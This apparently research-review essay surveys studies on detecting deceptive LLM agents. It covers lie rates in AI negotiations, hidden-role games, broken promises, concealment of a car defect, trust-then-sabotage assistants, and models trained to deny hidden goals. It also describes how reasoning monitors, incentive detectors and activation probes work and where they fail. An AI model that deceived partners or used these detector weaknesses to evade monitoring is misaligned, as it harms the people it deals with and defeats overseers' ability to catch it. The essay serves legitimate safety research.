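*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave more consistently when they exchange messages. If they do, a monitor would have less incoherence to deal with. The messages were cheap talk, meaning they bound nobody and had no direct effect on payoffs. Pairs of small language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of three related games. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each model sent its partner one sentence before every choice.

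Lorè and colleagues compared how models played with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and setting. The models switched between the two available actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 71 of the combinations and less steady in five. They also made the models choose the cooperative action more often.

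Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 account for most of the change. Without messages, both switched in more than nine rounds out of ten, which is odd but very easy to predict. The average reductions for Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 were only about 15 and 8 percentage points. The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. When the partner's latest message to Qwen was replaced with irrelevant text, about half of the immediate steadying effect remained.

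Steadiness also differs from keeping one's word. An agent that promised to cooperate in all ten rounds and defected in all ten would count as perfectly steady. For a monitor, an agent's recent actions may be a better guide to its next move when the agents are talking to each other than when they aren't, regardless of what they say.

### Results for newer models

Every model in these experiments is now out of date. Duffy and colleagues tracked promises by models from 2025. Lorè and colleagues published in September 2026 but used small models from earlier generations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released more capable models since those Shi and colleagues tested. No published study appears to measure how often the leading models of late 2026 break promises.

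Extrapolating from older models would be risky. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the rates at which models of about the same age broke their announcements differed by nearly 40 percentage points, and GPT-5 broke its announcements more often than the much smaller GPT-5-nano. More capable models will probably write fewer invalid orders and lose track of fewer promises. If so, planned deception and deliberate changes of plan would account for a larger share of broken promises, even if the total fell.

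The closest evidence on somewhat newer models is about lying rather than breaking promises. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated job offers, licences and prices in exercises from a business-school course. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 34%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 32% and Grok 4 11%. Each exercise ended once the two sides agreed on terms, so no model had the chance to break a deal.

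Lie rates varied a lot with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when the two sides had several issues to trade against each other and 50% when they haggled over a single price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss relies more on claims about things the other side can't check, such as costs or rival offers. A monitor that learned how often to expect lies in one kind of negotiation could therefore be badly wrong about the other, even with the same model.

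## Whether deceptive AI agents write differently

A monitor that reads only messages can't work unless agents that intend to deceive write differently from agents that don't. In several recent games they did, but most of the differences were small. The agents also usually got their roles from a prompt, and few of the games contained an agreement that an agent could later break.

### An interrogation game at a science festival

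*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors played at a science festival in Italy. Each player could ask two chatbots up to four questions each about a crime, such as an insulting email sent from the festival's own account, and then chose which one to shut down. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One had to tell the truth. The other had committed the crime in the story, and its prompt allowed but did not require it to lie. Players knew that exactly one might deceive them.

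Over three days, players finished 415 games and picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of them, or 56.6%, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Luck alone would produce a result this far from 50% less than 1% of the time, so players were not just guessing.

The researchers then counted a few features of the chatbots' answers.

| Average per answer | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
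|---|---|---|
| Questions back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.004 | 0.024 |

All of these differences except the one in ellipses were statistically significant, but the test treated answers from the same game as independent, which overstates the certainty. A logistic regression that used question marks, hedges, length and ellipses identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games. It gave the most weight to question marks, followed by hedges. Simply choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words was right in 60.8% of games, which was still more often than the players were.

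Choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one, so these scores are not directly comparable with the laboratory results on lie detection. A rough conversion is possible if the signs of deception follow a bell curve. Let d be the difference between deceptive and truthful chatbots in standard deviations, and Φ(x) the share of a bell curve that lies below x:

accuracy when judging one chatbot = Φ(d/2)

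accuracy when choosing between two = Φ(d/√2)

The players' 56.6% implies a d of about 0.24, which would give them 55% accuracy on one chatbot at a time, close to the 54% people achieve when judging other people. The program's 75.6% implies a d of about 0.98, or 69% accuracy on one chatbot. Even 69% may be too high, because players often asked both chatbots the same question, and comparing two answers to one question removes some of the random variation. A company that negotiates with a single AI agent has no second agent to compare it with, and the agent may not be lying.

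### What the players looked for

Most players tested the chatbots' stories rather than their style. In 65% of games, the player asked both chatbots much the same questions. In 43%, the player asked about specific facts, such as access logs or times, and in 37% the player accused a chatbot directly. None of these strategies clearly helped. Players who made an accusation were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds, and that accusing a chatbot gives it a chance to deny the charge convincingly. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average.

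The researchers conclude that players ignored the most useful signal. They infer this from the questions players asked and how often they were right, not from players' own explanations. Some players may have noticed that one chatbot kept asking them questions and taken it for friendliness.

### What the prompts explain

The strongest cue may come from the instructions. In all three of the game's stories, the deceptive chatbot had instructions to "divert" if the player asked a particular incriminating question, such as what it was doing at the time of the crime. One easy way to do that is to ask another question. The truthful chatbot had instructions to explain anything it left out, which would tend to lengthen its answers. The program may therefore have learned to tell the two prompts apart, and it might fail on a chatbot instructed to lie fluently and in detail.

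The researchers also trained and tested the program on the same three stories, and all the answers were in Italian and came from one model that is now old. The paper gives two totals for the number of answers, 1,876 and 2,269, and the second fits the reported average of 5.5 questions per game. More importantly for forecasting, every lie was about the past, and the chatbots made no promises that they could later break.

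### Hidden roles in Werewolf, Among Us and Mafia

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf between agents based on 12 language models. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who know one another and try to get the villagers voted out, while the villagers try to identify them. Some villagers have special powers and are expected to report what they learn, so the researchers compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. They also controlled for statement length and each model's habits.

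Wolves hedged more, as the deceptive chatbot did in Italy. They also used more words expressing certainty, more words expressing uncertainty and fewer aggressive words. These differences are tiny. Hedges, for example, produced about one extra match with the researchers' word list in every 1,700 words. Wolves also seemed to write more emotionally, but almost all of that difference came from the word *tai* ("too"), which one wolf used to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". The difference disappeared when the researchers removed *tai* from the list. A monitor based on word lists could easily make the same mistake and count a habit of argument as a feeling.

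Five language models judged single statements, half of which came from wolves, and were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time. The 69% estimated above for the Italian program falls within this range. But nobody checked whether the statements were true, so some of the wolves' statements may have been true and some of the villagers' false. Wolves also know more than villagers, which could affect how they write.

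A further experiment shows that the role itself changes the wording. The researchers gave six models the same conversation and told them they were either an ordinary villager or a wolf that should speak like a villager. The models used more words expressing certainty when they were told they were wolves.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and then have to avoid suspicion at meetings. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Google's Gemini sorted 34,882 statements by what the speaker was trying to do. About 98% were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next". Statements that assert a fact, including denials and alibis, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said.

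Assertions were therefore more than three times as common among impostors' statements, but a monitor that flagged only assertions would miss over 98% of what impostors said. The labels are also unreliable. Gemini sorted the statements three times, and all three labels matched in only 40.9% of cases. If it had labeled 98% of statements as directives each time, the three labels would have matched in at least 94% of cases. At least one round must have labeled far fewer statements as directives, so a gap of about one percentage point between the roles is weak evidence.

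The same researchers also sorted deceptive statements into three forms. Gemini's labels were much more consistent in this task.

| Form | Example from the paper | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." | 91.2% |
| Falsification | "I was in Medbay the whole time" | 2.2% |
| Concealment | "I finished my tasks quickly" (after a killing nearby) | 0.7% |

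Gemini could not classify the other 6%. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but leaves models free to be vague. This is plausible, and *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports similar vagueness in two models asked for misinformation. They used phrases such as "some experts" and "in recent months", which did not appear in their neutral texts on the same topics.

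Vagueness is still a doubtful sign of an impostor, because equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates. The paper has no category for honest statements, so Gemini may have counted harmless vagueness as deception. Some newer models also told outright lies in the business-school negotiations described earlier, with lie rates of 30% to 40%.

AI deceivers may be harder to spot than human ones, but the evidence is thin. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and name the two secret killers. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of games between GPT-4o agents and 58.6% of games between humans. Random guessing would have succeeded in 38% and 40%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the AI players deceived better, but they had only 35 AI games and 28 human ones, so the difference could easily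 be due to chance. The detector was also reading very different material, because the AI players wrote about 110 words per message and the humans about six.

### Forecasting an agent's next move from its messages

No study appears to have trained a program on conversations between AI negotiators and tested whether it could forecast a broken agreement. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) come closest in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. They had copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent chose whether to cooperate and then wrote its partner one sentence. The prompt made each agent neutral, benevolent or deceptive. The software reversed one choice in ten to imitate mistakes.

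The researchers measured how much an agent's message reduced uncertainty about its next choice. If cooperation and defection were equally likely, a message that revealed the choice would score 1 bit.

| Agent | Information in its messages | Promises to cooperate that it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.50 bits | 0% |
| Neutral | 0.49 bits | 1.1% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 bits | 84% |

The messages helped predict defection when agents kept their word, but were almost useless when they came from the deceptive agent. That agent promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which it defected and in 75% of those in which it cooperated. A partner who knew it was facing this kind of agent could ignore the promises and expect defection, but the messages would not help it predict the rare rounds in which the agent cooperated.

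Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the deceptive agent's promises showed which ones were false. They used 1,261 rounds in which it promised to cooperate. In 25 of these the promise was sincere, because the agent had chosen to cooperate but the software reversed its choice. Given one false promise and one sincere one, a program that read the messages would rank the false one as more suspicious 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 25 sincere promises, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 77%.

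This was an unusually favourable test for language cues, because the agent had already made its choice and the prompt restated that choice before the agent wrote.

Forecasts of people's behaviour suggest that a monitor built on a language model might also rely too heavily on an agent's promises. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 people who talked with AI agents and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Eight language models predicted each decision. On the same measure, where guessing scores 50%, they scored 80% from the person's earlier decisions, 70% from the conversations and 79% from both. Adding the latest conversation led the models to predict more often that people would do what they said. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when people kept their word and fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

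Researchers could run the missing test on data like those in Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*. In these games, AI agents wrote a private plan, announced a move of their own choosing and then acted. They broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described over 90% of the breaks. Many of these agents had therefore decided what to do before they wrote the announcement, so its wording could in principle contain a cue.

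### Differences between human and AI negotiators

A monitor trained on people would also work only if AI agents' normal habits were similar to people's. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,000 negotiations from online games between people. Three language models each wrote a reply in place of one of the players, and another model labelled the human and AI messages for eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and building rapport.

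The AI messages contained less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts. The researchers also read examples and found less rapport and less hedging. People joked, teased, changed their minds and wrote things like "if you have another option, then please use it", while the models mostly sounded confident. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar gap in a different task, where people used hedging terms about 40% more often than the models. If that gap also held in negotiations, an AI agent could hedge 40% more than usual and still look normal to a monitor trained on human messages.

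These habits can change with training. When Li and colleagues trained the models further on messages from players who were gaining territory, the models' tactics became more like people's. The study did not measure betrayal, and the models wrote single replies without continuing the game, so it can't show whether any of these tactics are linked to betrayal.

In the human games, players who built more rapport tended to gain more supply centres in the same year. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that the betrayers in Niculae and colleagues' study were cheerful because they were winning.

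### Why warmth is a poor guide to loyalty

The three models in the Diplomacy comparison showed less warmth than people, despite AI assistants' reputation for sounding friendly. How friendly an AI negotiator sounds depends largely on its model and instructions, and its owner has good reason to ask for warmth.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the MIT competition described earlier. Participants wrote the agents' prompts, and GPT-4.5 scored how warm and how dominant each prompt was. Agents with warmer prompts asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. They also reached more deals and earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned fewer points than colder agents, so their overall advantage came from avoiding failed negotiations.

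An owner who wants deals, whether or not they mean to honour them, therefore has a reason to choose a warm agent. If loyal and disloyal agents both sound warm for this reason, counterparts can't use warmth to tell them apart. A pleasant agent can also be very good at serving its own interests. In negotiations over several issues, the agent that earned the most points also made the second-best impression on its counterparts. The competition did not test loyalty directly, because agents had no later chance to break a deal.

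A sudden change of tone might still be informative, as it was in Diplomacy, but these studies mainly compare agents with one another rather than with their own earlier messages.

### Which human cues carry over

The table compares the direction of each cue in people and in AI agents. The studies measured different things, including lies, hidden roles and broken promises, so a match is only suggestive.

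| Cue | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | More from Diplomacy betrayers and from contestants who stole on *Golden Balls* | No test against defection; more deals for warm agents |
| Hedged or evasive wording | More from contestants who stole | More from the deceptive chatbot in RogueAI and from wolves in Werewolf |
| Words of certainty or sincerity | More in Diplomacy lies, such as "sincerely" | More from wolves in Werewolf |
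| Questions and requests | More from the victim shortly before a betrayal | More from the deceptive chatbot in RogueAI, but also from warm agents in the MIT competition |
| Length | Mixed results | Slightly shorter answers from the deceptive chatbot in RogueAI |
| Promise to cooperate | A good sign on game shows if explicit and voluntary | A good sign from neutral and benevolent agents, almost worthless from the deceptive one |

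Evasive wording is the cue most likely to carry over from humans to AI, because it appears in two AI studies with different models and languages. The human and AI versions differ slightly, though. A contestant who says "I will split if you do" sets a condition, while a chatbot that writes "perhaps" expresses doubt, which may be honest. Questions are less likely to carry over because their meaning depends on why they are asked. A negotiator that asks which delivery date suits you is probably looking for a deal, while a suspect who answers a question with a question may be avoiding an answer.

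A monitor for AI negotiators would therefore need training on AI messages, preferably from the model it monitors. Cui and colleagues had to account for differences between models before comparing wolves with villagers. However, a company often won't know which model the other side uses.

A monitor that doesn't know how an agent normally behaves can treat any oddity as a sign of guilt. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which AI agents built software together while secret saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and the other agents grew suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 eventually claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. The agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which was not a saboteur.

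## Monitors that use more than the messages

No cue in an agent's wording has proved reliable enough to forecast defections on its own. A monitor might do better if it also took into account how much the agent would gain by defecting, the agent's private reasoning, or the activity inside the model. Each of these has helped in at least one experiment, although most of the experiments tested for lies or concealed facts rather than broken agreements.

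### Working out who would gain

An experienced Diplomacy player who receives a generous offer will wonder what the sender would gain if the offer were false. CTRL-D, the detector in *Should I Trust You?*, makes a similar calculation in five steps:

1. A program converts the message into a proposal, which consists of the move the sender wants from the recipient and the move the sender promises in return.
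2. The program compares these with other moves the two players might make. Cicero's strategy module supplies the recipient's alternative.
3. Cicero's value function estimates how well each player would do under different combinations of moves. This is a part of Cicero that learned to estimate a player's future reward from the position on the board and everyone's moves.
4. Three subtractions measure how attractive the proposal is (bait), how much the recipient would lose if it were false (switch), and how much the sender would gain if the recipient fell for it (edge).
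5. A small neural network combines these three numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording and decides whether the message is a lie.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to send its army from Venice to Tyrolia, and promises to move its own army from Trieste to Serbia. Italy had planned to stay in Venice. If Italy agrees, Austria could break its promise and take Venice, which would be empty. The values in this table are invented, and higher is better.

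| | Austria moves to Serbia, as promised | Austria attacks Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy moves to Tyrolia, as asked | Italy 30, Austria 26 | Italy 12, Austria 34 |
| Italy stays in Venice | Italy 22, Austria 23 | Italy 21, Austria 20 |

Let r′ and s′ be the recipient's and sender's moves in the proposal, and let r and s be their alternatives. A pair of moves is worth u_R to the recipient and u_S to the sender.

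bait = u_R(r′, s′) − u_R(r, s′) = 30 − 22 = 8

switch = u_R(r′, s′) − u_R(r′, s) = 30 − 12 = 18

edge = u_S(r′, s) − u_S(r, s) = 34 − 20 = 14

All three are positive, so the offer would tempt Italy, hurt it if Austria attacked, and help Austria do so. The researchers call this pattern "too good to be true".

None of the three formulas compares what Austria gets by attacking with what it gets by keeping its promise. Austria gains 8 by attacking in this example (34 − 26). But if a lasting alliance with Italy made keeping the promise worth 40, Austria would lose 6 by attacking, and the bait, switch and edge would stay the same. This matters less if the program considers only attacks that make sense for Austria, but a program meant to forecast defections should probably include this comparison.

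### How well the incentive detector worked

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the games in which players had labelled their own lies. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on the same task in two ways. In the first, Llama was given the message, the board and the moves Cicero predicted for the sender, and judged whether the message was deceptive. In the second, it compared the predicted moves with the promised ones, and the program flagged the message if at least half did not match.

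| Detector | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 20 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 25 | 24 | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 455 | about 43 | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparing moves | about 34 | about 5 | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D's Matthews correlation is about 0.46, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for Niculae and colleagues' two forecasts of betrayal, though CTRL-D detects lies, which is a different task from forecasting betrayal. CTRL-D's precision is based on only 20 alarms, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

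Llama's direct judgments were barely better than chance. It flagged 455 messages, and the same number chosen at random would have included about 36 lies, only seven fewer than it found. Llama had Cicero's predictions, so information about likely moves was not enough by itself. The researchers found that it relied too heavily on those predictions and did not account for the many reasonable moves a player usually has. A current model might do much better.

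CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the program could extract. Those 41 included false excuses and insincere declarations of friendship, which the value function can't assess. If all 19 lies that CTRL-D caught contained a proposal, it caught about half (19 of 39) of the lies it was designed to find.

The monitor's one false alarm was on a message from Germany to Russia. Germany told Russia that Austria had asked for help against Warsaw, said it would refuse, and offered to stay out of the way of a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Many loyal allies have something to gain from betrayal, so a monitor that relied on incentives alone would make this mistake often.

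It is unclear how much the incentives contributed to CTRL-D's success, because the paper does not report results for the wording alone or the three values alone. The training and test messages also came from the same twelve games, so the network may have learned the habits of particular players.

The second test was closer to forecasting defection. The researchers ran CTRL-D on messages from Meta's collection of 40,000 Diplomacy games, where players had not labelled their lies. It flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers compared what the sender had committed to with the sender's final orders, and agreed with 72.7% of the alarms. They were looking for broken commitments, whether or not the sender was lying. They checked only messages that a detector had flagged, so the test does not show how many broken commitments CTRL-D missed.

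A similar detector for business would need something to replace Cicero's value function, which depends on fixed rules and many recorded and simulated games. A buyer rarely knows a supplier's costs, its other offers or how much it values future orders. But even a rough estimate of the supplier's incentives could help. If the price of steel rises by 30% after a supplier promises a fixed price, the supplier has more to gain by defaulting, however friendly its emails are.

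### Reading the agent's private reasoning

An agent's private reasoning may reveal its plans more directly than its incentives do. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor that read a seller's reasoning could protect a buyer.

Two AI agents negotiated over a 2016 Nissan Altima with an asking price of $12,600. A standard price guide valued the car at $10,990 to $12,540. The researchers told only the seller that the transmission was starting to fail and would probably need a replacement costing about $6,000 within three to six months, and they instructed it to conceal this. After each of the seller's replies, a third agent compared the seller's reasoning with its message. If this monitor detected concealment, it sent the buyer an alert with a short explanation before the buyer's next turn. The monitor was Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model, because the researchers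 wanted to test a cheap one.

Coffey and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition. When Qwen27B bought from the larger Qwen235B, the buyer walked away in about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. The seller did not know about the monitor. Walking away became more common in every pairing they compared, and when the two sides agreed, the price tended to be lower.

The alerts may have helped mainly by revealing the car's mechanical fault. In the paper's example, the alert quotes the seller's reasoning that "the shudder is temporarily masked and not documented", so the buyer learns about the fault as well as the seller's concealment. A warning without these details might have had a much smaller effect, but the experiment did not test one.

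The researchers also checked 60 alerts by hand, 20 for each of three sellers.

| Seller | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2B | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Qwen235B | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| All | 50 of 60 | 83.3% |

Qwen2B sometimes wrote incoherently or confused its role with the buyer's, which led to false alerts. The overall figure is hard to apply elsewhere because every seller had a car with a defect and instructions to hide it. For the same reason, the experiment does not show how often the monitor would flag an honest seller with a sound car.

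Recall is also unknown because the researchers checked only messages the monitor had flagged. The monitor raised 179 alerts per 100 negotiations when both agents were Qwen2B, but only 83 when both were Qwen235B. Coffey and colleagues suggest that the larger model's longer, more complex reasoning may have been too much for the small monitor. If so, the monitor would miss more concealment as sellers became more capable.

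### When a warned buyer still buys

Even with the monitor, many sales closed well above a fair price for the car, which was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500 after allowing for the cost of a new transmission. Qwen2B, the weakest buyer, walked away from Qwen235B in fewer than half of their monitored negotiations. When Qwen235B was the buyer, about 13% of monitored negotiations still ended in a poor deal for it.

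The weaker AI buyers received each warning in time to act on it, but often could not turn it into a suitable counter-offer. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found a different problem with people, who largely ignored warnings that came after they had formed an opinion. A simple rule, such as refusing any deal after an alert until a mechanic has inspected the car, might help the AI buyers more than a better monitor.

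The experiment is about concealed facts, and nobody in it broke an agreement.

### Whether private plans reveal a coming defection

Shi and colleagues provide better evidence on broken promises in *When Agents Lie*. In some of their games, agents had already planned to break nearly all of the announcements they broke, so a monitor that read their private plans could have predicted those breaches.

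The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Its plan showed the defection in only 4.5% of the cases where it broke its announcement. It usually changed course after hearing the other players' announcements, so a monitor that read only the plan would have missed the rest.

The high figures may also overstate how much a monitor could learn from ordinary private reasoning. The researchers asked each agent to write down its intended action and what it would announce, then showed it the plan again just before it acted. An agent in a real negotiation may never write such a plan, or may no longer have it in view when it acts.

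A negotiating partner would rarely see an agent's reasoning anyway. It is likely to contain the lowest price the agent will accept, so even an honest owner would have good reason to keep the reasoning private. A trusted third party could read it and pass on only an alarm, but would have to leave out the kind of explanation that made Coffey and colleagues' alerts so informative.

### How a probe works

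Private reasoning is still text that the model writes, and it may leave out what matters. Some researchers therefore look at the model's internal states. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers of calculation that determine what it writes next. The numbers at each layer are called activations.

A probe is a small program that reads activations. To train one, researchers run the model on examples of honest and deceptive text and record the activations at a chosen layer and word. They then usually fit a logistic regression, the method that Niculae and colleagues used to forecast betrayals. Instead of a politeness score or a count of planning words, its features are the activations h₁, h₂ and so on:

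estimated probability of deception = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This is a linear probe because the total is a weighted sum. Running the trained probe takes very little extra computation because the model already calculates the activations.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on six fairly small models to detect deception. Each model argued for both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and arguments for wrong answers were treated as deceptive. Probes on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, were close to chance. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 70% to 80%, and above 90% for versions trained to reason. The probes worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers.

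Boxo and colleagues then removed from the activations the pattern a probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. New probes kept working until the researchers had removed about 20 patterns from one of the smaller models and nearly 100 from some of the larger ones. Deception seems to have no single internal signal, and a probe trained on quiz answers could rely on patterns that are absent when an agent makes a false promise. The researchers also acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

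*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar result for separate probes trained on different types of deception. The probe trained on a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. The study did not test agents that plan and act over several steps, as a negotiator does.

### Features labelled "deception"

Another method breaks activations into thousands of features and uses a language model to label each one based on the text that activates it. A monitor could in principle watch only the features labelled "deception". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which a model had to either admit to a hidden role and probably lose, or lie about it. All 38 models lied at least once.

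Among the features examined in a few of these models, most with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during the lies. Turning such features down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop a model from mentioning bananas.

Unlabelled features appeared to work better in a second test, where they separated responses that carried out an insider trade from responses that refused. But the features that differed most concerned things like trade execution and quantities in structured data, so they may have reflected only whether a response contained a trade, which a reader could see from the text.

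### Models that researchers trained to lie

In most of these studies, researchers tell a model to lie or give it a strong reason to. An agent that learned to deceive during training could be harder to catch. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute by training models to have a secret and deny having it. For example, one model used feminine grammar when translating for a user because it believed she was a woman, but when she asked, it said it knew nothing about her gender.

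The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 85% | 52% |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Another language model, which judged the lies from training by reading the private reasoning, scored 82%. The comparison favours this judge, because the researchers kept only cases in which the private reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

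Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an influential earlier study had set the threshold for its probe. That study reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. After correcting the error, they put the share of lies caught at 73.2%.

Better training data has since improved the results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 examples of honest and false statements and trained larger probes that can read several layers and words at once. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. For five of the eight models, the probe had between a 90% and 99.7% chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest denial. The lowest figure among the other three was 63%.

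In one of their tests, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one of them had the goal. A monitor that saw only the words could do no better than guess, while a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the same weakness in a language model that judged transcripts. The model was the best detector overall on a large benchmark, but it failed on lies that depended on what the speaker knew.

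Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This simple method did about as well as their probe across the eight models, but it requires access to those probabilities, which a negotiating partner would not have.

### Why lie probes may miss defections

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that the model believes are false, not deceptive intent or true but misleading statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that many probes presented as deception detectors have effectively learned to detect lies. Like any lie detector, such a probe probably won't flag a promise that the agent intends to keep when making it but later breaks.

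Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a probe on promises. The wording of the deceptive agent's messages was only a weak guide to which promises were false, and predictions from the wording of its private reasoning were no better than guessing. The probe, applied to the agent's activations, separated the false promises from the sincere ones perfectly.

The perfect score is of limited use for forecasting because the probe read the activations at the point where the agent wrote down its choice, and anyone with that access could have read the choice itself. The score is also based on very few sincere promises. The result for private reasoning comes from a program that counted words and pairs of words, and a language model that followed the argument might have done better.

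Probes can also perform badly at the low false alarm rates that a practical monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that ranked a deceptive record above an honest one 97.9% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records when allowed to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when allowed to flag 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

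### Who could use each kind of evidence

The table compares what three parties could use: the company that owns the agent, the partner it negotiates with, and a platform that hosts the deal, such as an online marketplace.

| Evidence | Owner | Partner | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Knows its own side's well | Has to estimate the other side's | Has to estimate both, but may have records of past deals |
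| Private reasoning | Yes, unless the model's provider hides or filters it | Only if the owner shares it | Only if it runs the agents or requires owners to share it |
| Internal states | Only if it runs the model itself | No | Only if it runs the model itself |

The partner, who most needs the warning, has the least access to the agent. The agent's owner might want to monitor it, since a company can lose money and customers if its agent breaks agreements without permission. But an owner that wants its agent to defect has no reason to warn anybody, and the partner could not rely on that owner's assurance that the monitor had found nothing.

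*AgentDecept* suggests a partial way around the lack of access. It replayed records of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, another company's model, and applied the probe to GLM's activations. A partner could do the same with the messages it receives. However, the probe would then measure how GLM responds to the text, not what the other agent knows, so two identical denials would get the same score even if only one were a lie.

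A platform can observe many interactions, which neither side may be able to do. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested a monitor on this kind of record in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*. Three people and an AI assistant played 25 rounds of trivia. The assistant was helpful for ten rounds to gain trust, then tried to make the team lose. The monitor had access to the team's choices, the people's chat and how much they trusted each teammate, but not the trivia questions.

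With records of five or ten rounds, the better language models distinguished helpful from harmful behaviour about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single round, every model without further training on similar examples judged the assistant helpful. One model with this training caught every harmful round but also flagged about 18% of the helpful ones. Waiting for three flagged rounds before raising an alarm gave an accuracy of about 78%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the monitor could see the correct answers. Seeing them would have made the task much easier.

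This monitor detected sabotage only after it had begun. That could be early enough in a long relationship, but it would be too late if an agent behaved well until one large final deal. An agent's record can also go out of date quickly. In one of Shi and colleagues' games, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout.

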